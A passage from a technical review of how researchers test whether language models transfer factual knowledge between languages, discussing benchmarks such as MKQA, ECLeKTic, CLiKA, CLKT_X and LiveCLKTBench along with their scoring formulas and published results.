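XOR QA is still used, but not always to test search across languages. *CLEAR* (2026) uses XOR-Retrieve with English passages and questions in four other languages. But *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) pairs the questions with Wikipedia in their own language, so a system can score well there without transferring facts between languages.

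### Translated questions and answers from memory

Researchers often use translated questions for closed-book tests, because asking the same questions in every language makes scores comparable. *MKQA* (Longpre, Lu and Daiber, 2020) contains 10,000 questions that people asked in English, along with translations into 25 other languages and dialects. The answers are linked to Wikidata, a public database of facts, instead of to passages in documents, so the same questions can test both systems that search and models that answer from memory.

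One question is which country produces the most pistachios, and the listed answer is Iran. A model that answers correctly in Korean may have learned this from English pages or from Korean ones. Longpre and colleagues mostly chose questions whose answers don't depend on where the asker lives, which makes comparison fairer but favours facts that people write about in many languages. A model that learned each fact separately in each of the 26 languages and dialects could do equally well in all of them without any transfer.

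Failures on MKQA are more informative than successes. If a model answers "Iran" in English but not in Khmer, and it interpreted the Khmer question correctly, then the fact hasn't transferred to Khmer. The best system that Longpre and colleagues tested had an F1 score of 52.3% in English. In the language with the fewest resources, its score was only 5.7 points above a naive baseline.

### Questions that mix languages

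Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) tried to overcome this problem in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* by mixing languages within a question. They took MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, and translated parts of each question into French, German, Spanish or Italian. Even a model that had learned every fact separately in each language would then have to relate the languages to choose the right option.

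All 15 models did worse when the question and its four options were in randomly assigned languages. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% in English to 68.6%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's fell from 60.5% to 48.6%. Chua and colleagues call this a "crosslingual knowledge barrier", meaning that models struggle to use facts learned in one language to answer questions in another.

Their other formats suggest that much of the loss instead occurs because the models avoid an option in a different language from the rest, whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy was lowest when only the correct option was in another language. In that format the question is still in English, so the model can recall the fact in English and needs only to recognise a translation of the answer. The models should be able to do this, since Chua and colleagues found that they translated nearly as well as specialised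 systems. When only one of the wrong options was translated, accuracy was higher than on the original English questions.

Chua and colleagues interpret this as a bias against languages other than English, but it could also be a bias against whichever option looks different from the rest. Their formats didn't include one English option among three French ones, which would help to distinguish the two.

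Unfamiliarity with mixed questions is a less convincing explanation for the gap, at least for Llama 3. Five solved examples in the same mixed format raised its accuracy to 51.7%. Chua and colleagues report that this shrank the gap with English from 11.9 points to 8.9, but they use the English score without examples. Examples also raised the English score, to 65.0%, so the gap with examples in both conditions was about 13 points.

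A second set of experiments comes closer to testing transfer from memory. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on English questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then asked about these authors in five languages. The models scored highest on English questions, but the gap may be partly due to the scoring. The researchers measured each reply's word overlap with the English answer, because the models tended to reply in English whatever the language of the question. A correct reply in French would therefore have scored poorly.

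They also gave the models a multiple-choice quiz about Harry Potter, which avoids that problem. The models again did best in English, both before and after further training on English text about the books. The weaker French scores suggest that the models could recall some facts in English but not in French, though success in French wouldn't have demonstrated transfer, because people discuss Harry Potter in many languages. Training on general Wikipedia text that switched between languages improved the quiz scores, including in English. A keyword search found no Harry Potter characters or spells in that text, so the training probably made existing knowledge easier to use.

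### When language editions differ

Given the bias against foreign options, models might also neglect facts in foreign documents. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, tested this with about 12,000 question-answer pairs drawn from the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali editions of Wikipedia. They looked for facts that editors had added to an article in one of these languages but that were missing from the English article. For each model, they kept only questions about events after its training data ended, and only if the model answered them wrongly in both languages when given no documents.

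The model received both articles in random order, along with the question in either the source language or English. In the "knowledge gap" condition, the English article simply lacked the fact. In the "knowledge conflict" condition, the researchers had inserted a false version. For instance, the Japanese article on Shintaro Tsuji, the founder of the company behind Hello Kitty, said that he had given a rare interview to TV Tokyo, while the altered English article named Nippon TV. The main measure is

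$$\Delta = A_{\text{src}} - A_{\text{en}},$$

where $A_{\text{src}}$ and $A_{\text{en}}$ are the percentages of answers that match the original fact when the question is in the source language and in English.

In the gap condition, three open-weight models with 8 billion parameters had differences of 12.1 to 18.2 points. Five larger models showed little or no difference. When only the Chinese article contained the fact, GPT-5.5 answered 99.3% of the questions correctly in either language.

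With conflicting articles, the average difference across all eight models was 55.7 points. GPT-5.5 answered with the original fact for 87.5% of the Chinese questions but only 23.9% of the same questions in English, where it usually followed the altered English article instead.

Ki and colleagues ran two checks on this result. First, they put the false version in the source-language article and the original fact in the English one, and the preference reversed as expected. Across all five languages, GPT-5.5 now gave the original fact for 20.4% of source-language questions and 76.5% of English ones. Second, they put the original fact in both articles, and the difference almost disappeared for most models. So the large models could read the article in the other language, and their answers changed because they favored the article in the language of the question.

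Fine-tuning reduced this preference in the three smaller models. In a Llama 3.1 model, the difference fell from 63.0 to 1.5 points on conflicts where the model had originally shown the preference. But the training rewarded the model for giving the source-language answer, so it doesn't teach a model to report both versions when sources disagree. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that hearing about both would serve users better in such cases.

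### Claims that each route can support

A system that searches English pages and answers correctly in Korean may have transferred contextual knowledge. To establish this, a researcher has to show that the system couldn't have answered without the pages. Ki and colleagues checked this for every question. XOR QA has no such check, and a recent model may well have learned in training who led the French government in 1993. Even with the check, a successful search doesn't show whether the model can use facts from its English training data in Korean.

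A closed-book test can provide evidence that parametric knowledge transfers between languages, but not if the model could have learned the tested facts in every language, as is the case for many of MKQA's questions. The test needs facts with a known source language, like those in Goldman and colleagues' *ECLeKTic*. *ECLeKTic* also has an open-book version, which shows whether the model can answer when given the source passage.

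## Testing knowledge transfer with facts recorded in only one language

A model that correctly names the capital of China in both English and Spanish may have transferred the fact from one language to the other, or it may have learned the fact separately in each. The answers to many MKQA questions could also be learned separately in each language.

### Consistency between languages

Early tests of factual knowledge used the same facts in every language. *Multilingual LAMA* (2021) tested multilingual BERT this way in 53 languages. The model could retrieve the right person, place or thing in many of them, but it did clearly better in English than in languages such as Japanese and Thai. This suggests it doesn't store such facts in a form that works for every language.

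Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model knows the same facts in two languages. A model could complete 30% of a set of statements correctly in Dutch and 30% in Turkish without getting a single one right in both. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, describe an earlier measure by Jiang and colleagues that takes this into account:

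$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{statements completed correctly in both languages}}{\text{statements completed correctly in at least one of them}}.$$

For multilingual BERT, the best pair was English and Dutch, with an overlap of only 34%.

Qi and colleagues wanted to count shared errors too, since a model that gives the same wrong answer in two languages is still consistent. Their measure, RankC, compares rankings. For the statement "Steve Jobs worked for", the model gets ten candidates, including Apple, Google, Nintendo and Berlin, and ranks them by probability in each language. The score for one statement is

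$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \, P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{-k}},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates and $P@j$ is the share of candidates that the top $j$ places of the two rankings have in common. RankC for a pair of languages is the average over all statements.

The weights fall quickly, so with ten candidates, first place determines 63% of the score. If a model ranks Apple first and Google second in English, but reverses them in Greek and keeps the other eight in the same order, it scores 37%.

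Qi and colleagues applied RankC to 6,792 statements, each in 17 languages. Average consistency was low in all three main models they compared, and lowest (25%) in BLOOM-3b, a model with 3 billion parameters. That is not far above the roughly 16% that two unrelated rankings of ten candidates would score on average. Among BLOOM models, a roughly fivefold increase in parameters raised average accuracy from 21.1% to 26.0%, but raised average RankC by only 2 points.

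RankC was higher for some pairs, such as English and Spanish, and Qi and colleagues infer that the models share a good deal of knowledge between these languages. But English and Spanish pages also cover many of the same subjects, and RankC can't distinguish shared storage from learning the same fact separately in each language. Agreement on wrong answers is slightly better evidence of sharing, because accurate texts in two languages wouldn't teach the same mistake. A misleading cue could still produce such agreement. For example, a model might place anyone with an Italian-sounding name in Italy, whatever the language of the question.

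RankC is still used in work on making models more consistent, including *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) and *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). Consistency is a reasonable goal, since users would like the same answer in any language. But testing transfer requires facts that the model is unlikely to have learned separately in two languages.

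### How ECLeKTic selects its questions

Goldman and colleagues couldn't search the training data of commercial models for such facts, so they used Wikipedia as a guide. If the German edition has an article on a subject and 11 other editions don't, they assume that a model has read about it mainly in German. They built and ran their benchmark, ECLeKTic, in six steps:

1. Take the July 2023 editions of Wikipedia in English, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish. From each, sample 100 articles with no equivalent in the other 11, at least 200 characters of text and at least 100 views in 2023.
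2. Give Gemini the first ten sentences of each article and have it write a question about one concrete fact, together with the answer.
3. Have native speakers discard questions that give away the answer, refer to the article or ask about general knowledge such as science. The same people add any details that a foreign reader would need. A Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor", for example, now specifies the Israeli version.
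4. Machine-translate each question, answer and passage into the other 11 languages, and have people check the translations. Drop questions that can't be translated, such as those about the meaning of a word in the source language.
5. Ask the model each question in all 12 languages, with no instructions, solved examples or passage.
6. Have Gemini 2.0 Flash judge each answer against the translated passage.

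The checks left 384 questions from about 1,200 articles. Translation added 4,224 versions, for a total of 4,608 items. One article that appeared only in the Indonesian edition was about the Sarwadharma inscription, a text from eastern Java written in 1269. Goldman and colleagues use it to illustrate how users may get a detailed reply in Indonesian but not in German or Chinese.

The questions include 64 from Hindi Wikipedia but only 16 from German Wikipedia, so an average over all questions gives transfer from Hindi four times as much weight as transfer from German.

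A model used as the judge can accept a correct name in an unexpected spelling, which literal matching would reject. The judge doesn't need to have learned the fact, because it is given the passage. But Gemini models generated the questions and judged the answers, and two of the eight models in the first test were also Gemini models. Bajpai and colleagues later used a majority vote of three judges from different developers, to limit any bias toward a judge's own model family. A Gemini model still ranked first, but it was also one of the three judges.

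### Overall success and the transfer score

Goldman and colleagues define two scores. Let $D$ be the set of all items, and let $K$ be the items whose question the model answers correctly in the source language. $M(q_s)$ and $M(q_t)$ are the model's answers in the source and target languages, and $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the correct ones. Then

$$S_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \mathbb{1}\big[M(q_s)=a_s \wedge M(q_t)=a_t\big],$$

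$$S_{\text{transfer}} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{K} \mathbb{1}\big[M(q_s)=a_s \wedge M(q_t)=a_t\big].$$

The term in the sums is 1 if both answers are correct and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model gets the same 100 questions in German and then in Korean. It answers 60 correctly in German and 39 of those also in Korean. Its overall success is 39/100, or 39%, and its transfer score is 39/60, or 65%. If it also answers five questions correctly in Korean that it got wrong in German, neither score changes. Jiang and colleagues' overlap measure would include those five in the denominator, which gives 39/65, or 60%.

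Overall success equals accuracy in the source language times the transfer score (0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39), so it can rise because a model recalls more facts in the source language or because it transfers a larger share of them. The transfer score measures only the second, but it is less meaningful for a model that recalls very little. A model that correctly answered only 4 of the 384 questions in the source language, and answered those 4 correctly in every other language, would have a transfer score of 100%.

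In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success, at 41.6%, with a transfer score of 65.0%. GPT-4o scored 38.8% and 67.0%. Dividing overall success by the transfer score gives the share of questions each model answered correctly in the source language, which was about 64% for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 58% for GPT-4o. Gemini therefore led because it recalled more facts, although it transferred a slightly smaller share of them. Olmo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had an overall success of 1.6% and a transfer score of 17.2%.

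The two best transfer scores, from Gemini 2.0 Pro and GPT-4o, each have a published margin of error of 1.8 points, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The margins are probably too narrow, because they are about the size one gets by treating every item as an independent test, even though the 12 versions of a question all depend on the same fact.

### Source-language items and popular pages

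The 4,608 items in these results include the 384 original questions, whose source and target languages are the same, so every correct answer to one counts as a successful transfer. Goldman and colleagues acknowledge this in a chart of scores by language pair, which shows perfect transfer from every language to itself. Qi and colleagues left same-language pairs out of their averages.

If the overall averages do include these items, a model that transferred nothing would still have a transfer score of 1/12, or 8.3%. The score for the other 11 languages would be

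$$t = \frac{12\,S_{\text{transfer}} - 1}{11}.$$

This hardly changes the best models' transfer scores but nearly halves the worst model's. Gemini 2.0 Pro drops from 65.0% to 61.8%, and Olmo 2 from 17.2% to 9.7%.

Goldman and colleagues made a second version of the benchmark because they were concerned that articles in only one of 12 Wikipedias might cover very obscure subjects. From each edition, they took the 200 most viewed articles in April 2023 that were missing from at least one of the others. This produced 964 questions, which they asked only in languages whose Wikipedia had no article on the subject, and so never in the source language.

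| Model | Transfer score, main version | Same score without source-language items | Transfer score, popular pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 65.0 | 61.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.3 | 58.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.8 | 57.2 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.3 | 34.9 | 33.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 38.9 | 33.3 | 31.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.5 | 16.5 | 18.9 |
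| Olmo 2 7B | 17.2 | 9.7 | 9.3 |

The four small models' published scores are 4.6 to 7.9 points higher on the main version than on popular pages. Without the source-language items, scores on the two versions differ by at most 2.4 points. One would expect this pattern if the main averages include those items.

The ranking of models by overall success was the same on popular pages, and Goldman and colleagues conclude from these pages that their results don't depend on how they chose the articles. But without the source-language items, three of the four large models scored 3.3 to 6.9 points higher on popular pages. Popular subjects are more likely to appear outside Wikipedia, including on pages in the target languages, so some of the extra correct answers may not involve transfer.

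### Script and direction

Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian), but the score for each language pair is based on very few questions. Portuguese supplied 28 questions, and the model probably answered 17 of them correctly in Portuguese, since 4/17 is the only fraction with a denominator of 28 or less that rounds to 23.5%. The 100% score for German to Indonesian is based on at most 16 questions.

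A broader and more reliable pattern is that transfer was high among the seven languages that use the Latin alphabet. Indonesian did about as well as the other six, both as a source and as a target, even though it isn't related to them. Japanese facts also transferred better to Chinese, which shares many characters with Japanese, than to other languages. Goldman and colleagues suggest that script matters more than language family. The consistency scores of Qi and colleagues also suggest this, since Vietnamese and Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet too, were highly consistent with English, French and Spanish.

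Bajpai and colleagues found that the effect of script was specific to recall. On a scale where 100 means equal performance in the source and target languages, their 20 models averaged 79.1 on ECLeKTic when the two languages shared a script and 61.7 when they didn't. On school mathematics, the averages were almost equal (89.6 and 89.1), and on exam questions the average was slightly higher when the scripts differed (80.9) than when they matched (79.0). This comparison may understate the effect on exam questions because the source language for those questions was always English, and the languages that share its script included Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, for which models have little training text.

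One likely reason for the difference is that factual questions depend on names. An Indonesian question about a German actor contains the name exactly as it appears on German pages, while a Korean question contains a transcription that the model may never have seen. The model may also have to transcribe the answer. But spelling the answer can't be the whole problem, because accuracy also falls on the roughly one-fifth of ECLeKTic's questions that ask for a date. Bajpai and colleagues report 31.4% accuracy on these in the source language and 23.1% in the target languages. A year such as 1269 looks the same in German and Korean text, so much of that loss must come from failing to recognise the subject or recall the date.

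Transfer also depended on direction. The average transfer score was 78.6% for facts from Hindi Wikipedia, mainly because of high scores in Chinese and the Latin-script languages, but only 59.6% when Hindi was the target. The selection method may partly explain this difference. Indian newspapers and websites publish a great deal in English, so a model's training data could include English text about a subject covered only in the Hindi edition of Wikipedia. One test question, for example, is about the founding date of Kreeda Bharati, an Indian sports organisation. A model might answer it correctly in English without any transfer, or in French by transfer from English rather than Hindi.

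### Model size

Goldman and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to over 70 billion parameters. Overall success rose with almost every increase in size. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, then gained only about 7 points as model size grew another fivefold. The larger models thus improved mainly by recalling more facts in the source language.

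In Bajpai and colleagues' results, Google's Gemma 3 models show a similar pattern. Their transfer scores were 32.1% with 1 billion parameters, 45.8% with 4 billion, 56.2% with 12 billion and 58.8% with 27 billion. Accuracy in the target languages still rose from 15.2% to 19.8% between the 12-billion and 27-billion models. So a larger model in the same family may correctly answer more questions about German facts in Korean, even if the share of facts it transfers from those it can recall in German is hardly any larger.

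### Scores from 2026

By April 2025, Goldman and colleagues had tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached an overall success of 52.6% and a transfer score of 77.0%. In June 2026, Bajpai and colleagues published results for 20 models, including these:

| Model | Accuracy, source language | Accuracy, target languages | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
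| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 | 44.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9 | 44.5 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 53.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.4 | 4.6 | 32.1 | 48.2 |

These transfer scores aren't directly comparable with the ones from 2025, because Bajpai and colleagues tested only the 11 other languages as targets, asked each question ten times and told the models to give just the answer. The 2025 scores also included questions in the source language. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 77.0% would be about 74.9%, so Gemini 3 Flash's lead is probably somewhat larger than in the published scores. Turning off reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's transfer score from 66.0% to 44.9%, even though each answer is a single fact.

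Bajpai and colleagues argue that the transfer score is a poor way to compare models because it tends to rise with accuracy in the source language. This happens when recall is unreliable. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time in German and half the time in Korean. If it gets one attempt in each language, it will be right in Korean only half the times it is right in German, so its transfer score for the question is 50%. A model that always answered correctly in both languages would score 100%, although neither model is more accurate in one language than in the other.

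They express this with $s$, the share of attempts at a question that succeed in the source language, and $T$, the share that succeed in a target language. If $p(s)$ is the distribution of $s$ over the questions, the transfer score is

$$\tau = \frac{\int_0^1 p(s)\, s\, E[T \mid s]\, ds}{\int_0^1 p(s)\, s\, ds}.$$

For a model that does equally well in both languages, $E[T \mid s] = s$. If its success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives (1/3)/(1/2), or about 67%, instead of 100%.

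Their alternative is the hardness-adjusted transfer (HAT) score. It is the slope $m$ of a straight line through zero that best predicts a question's success rate in the target languages, $t_i$, from its success rate in the source language, $s_i$:

$$\text{HAT} = \arg\min_m \sum_i (t_i - m s_i)^2.$$

If $m$ is 0.8 and the model answers a question correctly in all ten attempts in the source language, it should answer correctly in about eight of ten attempts in another language. The two GPT-OSS models have almost the same HAT score (80.1 and 82.2), while their transfer scores differ by 7.5 points. Judged by HAT, the larger model recalls more but transfers no better. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash differ by 12 points in transfer score but by only 2.9 points in HAT.

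The HAT score needs ten attempts at each question and is imprecise for weak models. For Gemma 3 1B, the 95% confidence interval runs from 34.9 to 61.0. It also measures something different from the transfer score. The transfer score is useful in practice because it estimates how likely the model is to answer correctly in Korean after answering correctly in German. The HAT score is better for deciding whether a new training method has improved transfer or only recall.

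The claim that recall across languages has stopped improving depends on how models are grouped. Bajpai and colleagues found no progress on ECLeKTic when a search procedure chose which newer models to group with the older ones. When they divided the models by whether their training data ended before January 2025, the median HAT score rose from 65.2 in the older group to 75.0 in the newer one. This gain was larger in points than the gain on school mathematics, where scores were already close to the maximum. But the older group contains only open-weight models, many of them small, while the newer one includes the commercial Gemini and Claude models, so the rise could reflect size or training methods as much as progress over time.

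### What a missing article shows

ECLeKTic doesn't directly measure $S_{\text{without}}$, the score a model would get in the target language if it had never read the fact in the source language. Goldman and colleagues in effect assume that this score is close to zero. They reason that speakers of a language have little interest in a subject that its Wikipedia doesn't cover, so the subject will be rare on the rest of the web in that language.

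Some questions don't fit this assumption because a model can guess the answer. One German question asks in which country AFN Bremerhaven was located. Bremerhaven is a city in Germany, so a model with no knowledge of AFN Bremerhaven could answer correctly in all 12 languages. It would get credit for transferring a fact it had guessed from the name. Requiring a correct answer in the source language doesn't rule this out, because the model can guess in German too.

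Requiring a correct answer in the source language does exclude many other lucky answers. Gemma 3 1B answered 5.4% of the questions correctly in the source language and had a transfer score of 32.1%, so it was right in both languages on about 1.7% of items. Its accuracy in the target languages was 4.6%, so more than half of its correct answers there were on items it had got wrong in the source language. Some were probably guesses, and others may have been facts it could recall only occasionally. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share was about one in eight. Accuracy in the target language is therefore a particularly poor measure of transfer for weak models.

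Leakage is harder to detect because a fact can appear in a news report, a fan site or a Wikipedia article on a related subject, even if its own subject has no article in the target language. A large model might learn the fact from a few such mentions. The popular-pages version can't test for this, because it also relies on missing articles. It shows that the results are similar for better-known subjects, but the training data may have covered those subjects in more than one language.

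The assumption also weakens with time. Wikipedia editors may have added articles since July 2023, and Goldman and colleagues expect the benchmark to need updating. They also published the questions and answers online in all 12 languages, so newer models could have trained on them. Such training is unlikely to explain Gemini 3 Flash's score, because the model's training data ends in January 2025, before the benchmark came out. Claude Opus 4.7 has training data up to January 2026, but it didn't transfer more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose data ends eight months earlier.

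All these problems tend to make transfer look better than it is. In other languages, Gemini 2.0 Pro missed over a third of the facts it had answered correctly in the source language, even with some help from guesses and leakage, so its true rate of transfer was probably lower still. Errors in translation or judging can make transfer look worse, but they can't account for most of the failures, because Gemini 2.0 Flash answered nearly all the questions correctly when Goldman and colleagues gave it the source passage.

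The successes are more doubtful, because outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model's training data also contained the fact in the target language. Olmo 2's training data is public, so researchers could search it for each fact in each language. But Olmo 2 answered only about 9% of the questions correctly in the source language, which leaves few successes to examine. Researchers can instead control which facts appear in a model's training data, and in which languages.

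## Testing knowledge transfer by adding or removing training data

Controlling the training text gives stronger evidence of transfer than inferring a fact's source language from missing Wikipedia articles. In knowledge injection, experimenters teach an existing model new facts in the source language and then test whether it can recall them in other languages. The facts can be invented, or real but too recent to be in the model's original training data. Experimenters can also delete a fact from the target-language text before training a model on that text.

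The injected facts have to be the ones tested. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 100,000 Korean statements about Korean culture. Its score on English versions of Korean exam questions hardly changed (62.8% before and 62.9% after), and they concluded that transfer from Korean to English was ineffective. But the statements weren't directly related to the exam questions, and the score on the Korean versions didn't rise either (65.5% before and 65.3% after). The training apparently taught the model nothing useful for the exam that could have transferred to English.

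### Invented places

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly*, built the CLiKA benchmark to distinguish three levels of what they call knowledge alignment. Performance means doing equally well in different languages, consistency means giving the same answers, and conductivity means retrieving in one language what the model learned in another. Only conductivity amounts to cross-lingual knowledge transfer. With German as the target language, the conductivity test has five steps:

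1. Have ChatGPT invent English names for 400 places and 20 continents, and translate them into German. "Tempest Hollow", for example, becomes "Sturmhain".
2. Assign each place to a continent at random, so that no model can work out the answer. Tempest Hollow is in Vividora.
3. Fine-tune a model on the translated names and on English questions and answers about all 400 places, each in ten wordings.
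4. Include German questions and answers about half the places, which shows the model what such questions look like in German.
5. Ask in German about the other 200 places.

The score for a target language $X$ is

$$\text{XRR}(X) = \max\left\{\frac{n_{\text{en}X}}{n_{\text{en}}} - A_r,\ 0\right\},$$

where $n_{\text{en}}$ is the number of correct answers in English, $n_{\text{en}X}$ is the number correct in both languages, and $A_r$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, here 1 in 20. This is the transfer score with chance subtracted, so perfect transfer would give 0.95.

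No model came close, and the best score for any of the three chat models in any language was 0.135. LLaMA 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters scored 0.12 in French, 0.08 in German and zero in Chinese, Japanese and Hebrew. Baichuan 2 also scored zero in Chinese, even though it was pre-trained on a mixture of English and Chinese that contained more Chinese than LLaMA 2's data.

The same models looked consistent on real facts about cities and historical figures. When the base LLaMA 2 model answered a question correctly in Chinese, it also did so in English 96% of the time. Gao and colleagues infer that its training text covered the same facts in both languages, because so little knowledge seemed to transfer between languages. However, this measure of consistency is high for any model that does very well in English. If a model answers 95% of all questions correctly in English, it will also answer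 correctly in English about 95% of the questions it got right in Chinese, even if its knowledge in the two languages is unrelated.

### Invented people

*Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* introduces a benchmark called CLKT_X, which avoids this problem by using harder questions about when and where 400 real people from Wikidata were born and when they died. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered 52% of the questions correctly in English. But of the questions it answered correctly in each other language, it also answered about 90% or more correctly in English, compared with about 52% expected by chance.

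The second part of CLKT_X has 400 invented people with Polish names, each with a year of birth, a year of death and a home in one of 20 Polish cities. Training follows CLiKA's pattern, with facts about all 400 people in English and facts about half of them in the target language too. It continues until the model answers at least 90% of a set of check questions correctly. The test covers the people described only in English.

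| Llama 3 8B | Real people: accuracy | Real people: correct answers also correct in English | Invented people: accuracy | CLiKA's invented places: accuracy | CLiKA's invented names: translated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 50.5 | 93.6 | 46.8 | 7.0 | 89.3 |
| Italian | 52.8 | 89.8 | 46.1 | 11.0 | 86.2 |
| Polish | 49.7 | 92.3 | 27.9 | 7.5 | 75.2 |
| Chinese | 49.5 | 93.8 | 26.6 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
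| Japanese | 47.8 | 93.6 | 14.9 | 4.5 | 0.2 |

The model answered almost as many questions about real people when asked in Japanese as when asked in French, but far fewer questions about invented people when asked in Japanese. It had probably read about many of the real people in Japanese, so its consistency on those questions is weak evidence of transfer.

The overlap also depends on which language's correct answers it is measured against. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 21% of the questions about real people correctly in English and 7% in Japanese. Three quarters of its correct Japanese answers were also correct in English, but only about a quarter of its correct English answers were also correct in Japanese. The second share is the relevant one for a user who wants English knowledge in Japanese. The paper's formula describes this second share, but its published figures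 can only be the first.

Continued pre-training in Polish improved the 8-billion-parameter model's transfer but hardly changed the consistency between its Polish and English answers. The further-trained model answered 42.4% of the Polish questions about invented people correctly, compared with 27.9% for the original, although it was less accurate about real people in both languages. Extra Japanese pre-training raised the Japanese score from 14.9% to 18.8%, while extra Chinese pre-training made almost no difference to the Chinese score.

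### Translated names

CLiKA's scores are so low partly because its questions require a model to match names across languages as well as recall facts. To answer a question about Sturmhain in German, a model has to connect Sturmhain with Tempest Hollow, recall that Tempest Hollow is in Vividora, and give Vividora's German name. A mistake at any step makes the answer wrong. The names also contain errors. Some places with different English names have the same name in the target language, and some invented places received the names of real ones.

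Gao and colleagues recognised that the extra steps might make the test too hard. In a smaller experiment, they asked for the year in which an invented city was founded, so the model did not have to translate the answer. LLaMA 2 Chat's score rose to 0.26 in German but stayed around 0.01 in Chinese.

But knowing the translations isn't enough, as the Llama model's near-chance French score on CLiKA shows. A model may translate a name when asked and still fail to use that translation when answering a different question. In a related result for real facts, *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that adding the subject's English name to a question in another language improved both accuracy and consistency. For example, a Japanese question about France would include "France" in brackets.

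CLKT_X avoids this step by keeping the Polish spelling of names in every language. A Chinese question about an invented person contains the same name the model saw in English, but a real Chinese question would often write the name in Chinese characters. CLiKA therefore probably understates transfer, and CLKT_X may overstate it for names that change between languages.

Spelling can't explain all of the remaining failures. In French, the Llama model named the right city for 66.1% of the invented people but gave the right year for only 37.1% of the births and deaths, even though years are written the same way in French and English. Guessing accounts for little of this difference, since a random choice among the 20 cities would be right 5% of the time.

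CLKT_X is also more precise because it has 6,000 test questions per language, while CLiKA has 200. Its published margins of error are about one percentage point, but they are calculated as if every question were independent. The questions cover only 600 facts, each worded ten ways, so the true margins are probably wider, though they would still be narrow enough to tell the French and Japanese scores apart. CLiKA's scores in the table are so close to chance that they hardly distinguish the languages.

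### Recent films, songs and matches

Guo and colleagues object to testing transfer with invented facts. A model might fail to transfer an invented fact because the fact conflicts with the model's existing knowledge or has too little connection to it. A new film, by contrast, has actors and a director who may already appear in the model's training data. Their benchmark, LiveCLKTBench, therefore uses real events that are too recent to be in that data.

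The tested version of the benchmark covers 30 films, 30 songs and 20 sports matches from January to August 2025. The newest of the six models had training data up to June 2024, so every event met the benchmark's requirement of a six-month gap, which helps keep trailers and other early publicity out of the training data.

For each of these, GPT-4o mini wrote multiple-choice questions from a source document, such as a match report, and translated the document and questions into the other languages. One question is about the final score of a baseball game between the Los Angeles Dodgers and the Toronto Blue Jays. Three people checked a sample, and of the questions on which they agreed, they approved 95%. Guo and colleagues then trained each model to predict the next word of the documents in one of five languages (English, French, Spanish, Japanese or Mandarin) and tested it on the questions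 in all five. Unlike the training in CLiKA and CLKT_X, this training used only the source language and didn't include questions and answers.

Average transfer scores ranged from 0.57 for OLMo 2 to 0.75 for Qwen 2.5, and overall success from 0.22 for OLMo 2 to 0.41 for Gemma 2. Qwen transferred the largest share of what it answered correctly in the source language, but Gemma answered more questions correctly in both languages.

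These transfer scores look much better than CLKT_X's results, but they aren't corrected for the 25% that guessing gives. If a model knows the answer in the target language for a share $k$ of the items it got right in the source language, and guesses the rest, its transfer score will be

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

By this formula, Qwen's $k$ would be about 0.66 and OLMo's about 0.42. But models also guess in the source language. OLMo's two scores imply that it answered about 39% of the source-language questions correctly, which it could have done by knowing 19% of the answers and guessing the rest. In that case, about half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, with no knowledge behind them to transfer. These guesses lower the transfer score, so correcting only for guesses in the target language could make transfer look worse than it is.

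Some guesses will also agree across languages. One question is about the main theme of the lyrics of Alex Warren's song "Ordinary", with "Love and longing" among the options. A model that always chooses the most likely theme for a pop song would give the same answer in every language, which would count as transfer if the answer were correct. The final score of a match is harder to guess. All six models had their lowest transfer scores on sports, between 0.47 and 0.64, compared with 0.62 to 0.81 on music, and guessing may explain part of the difference.

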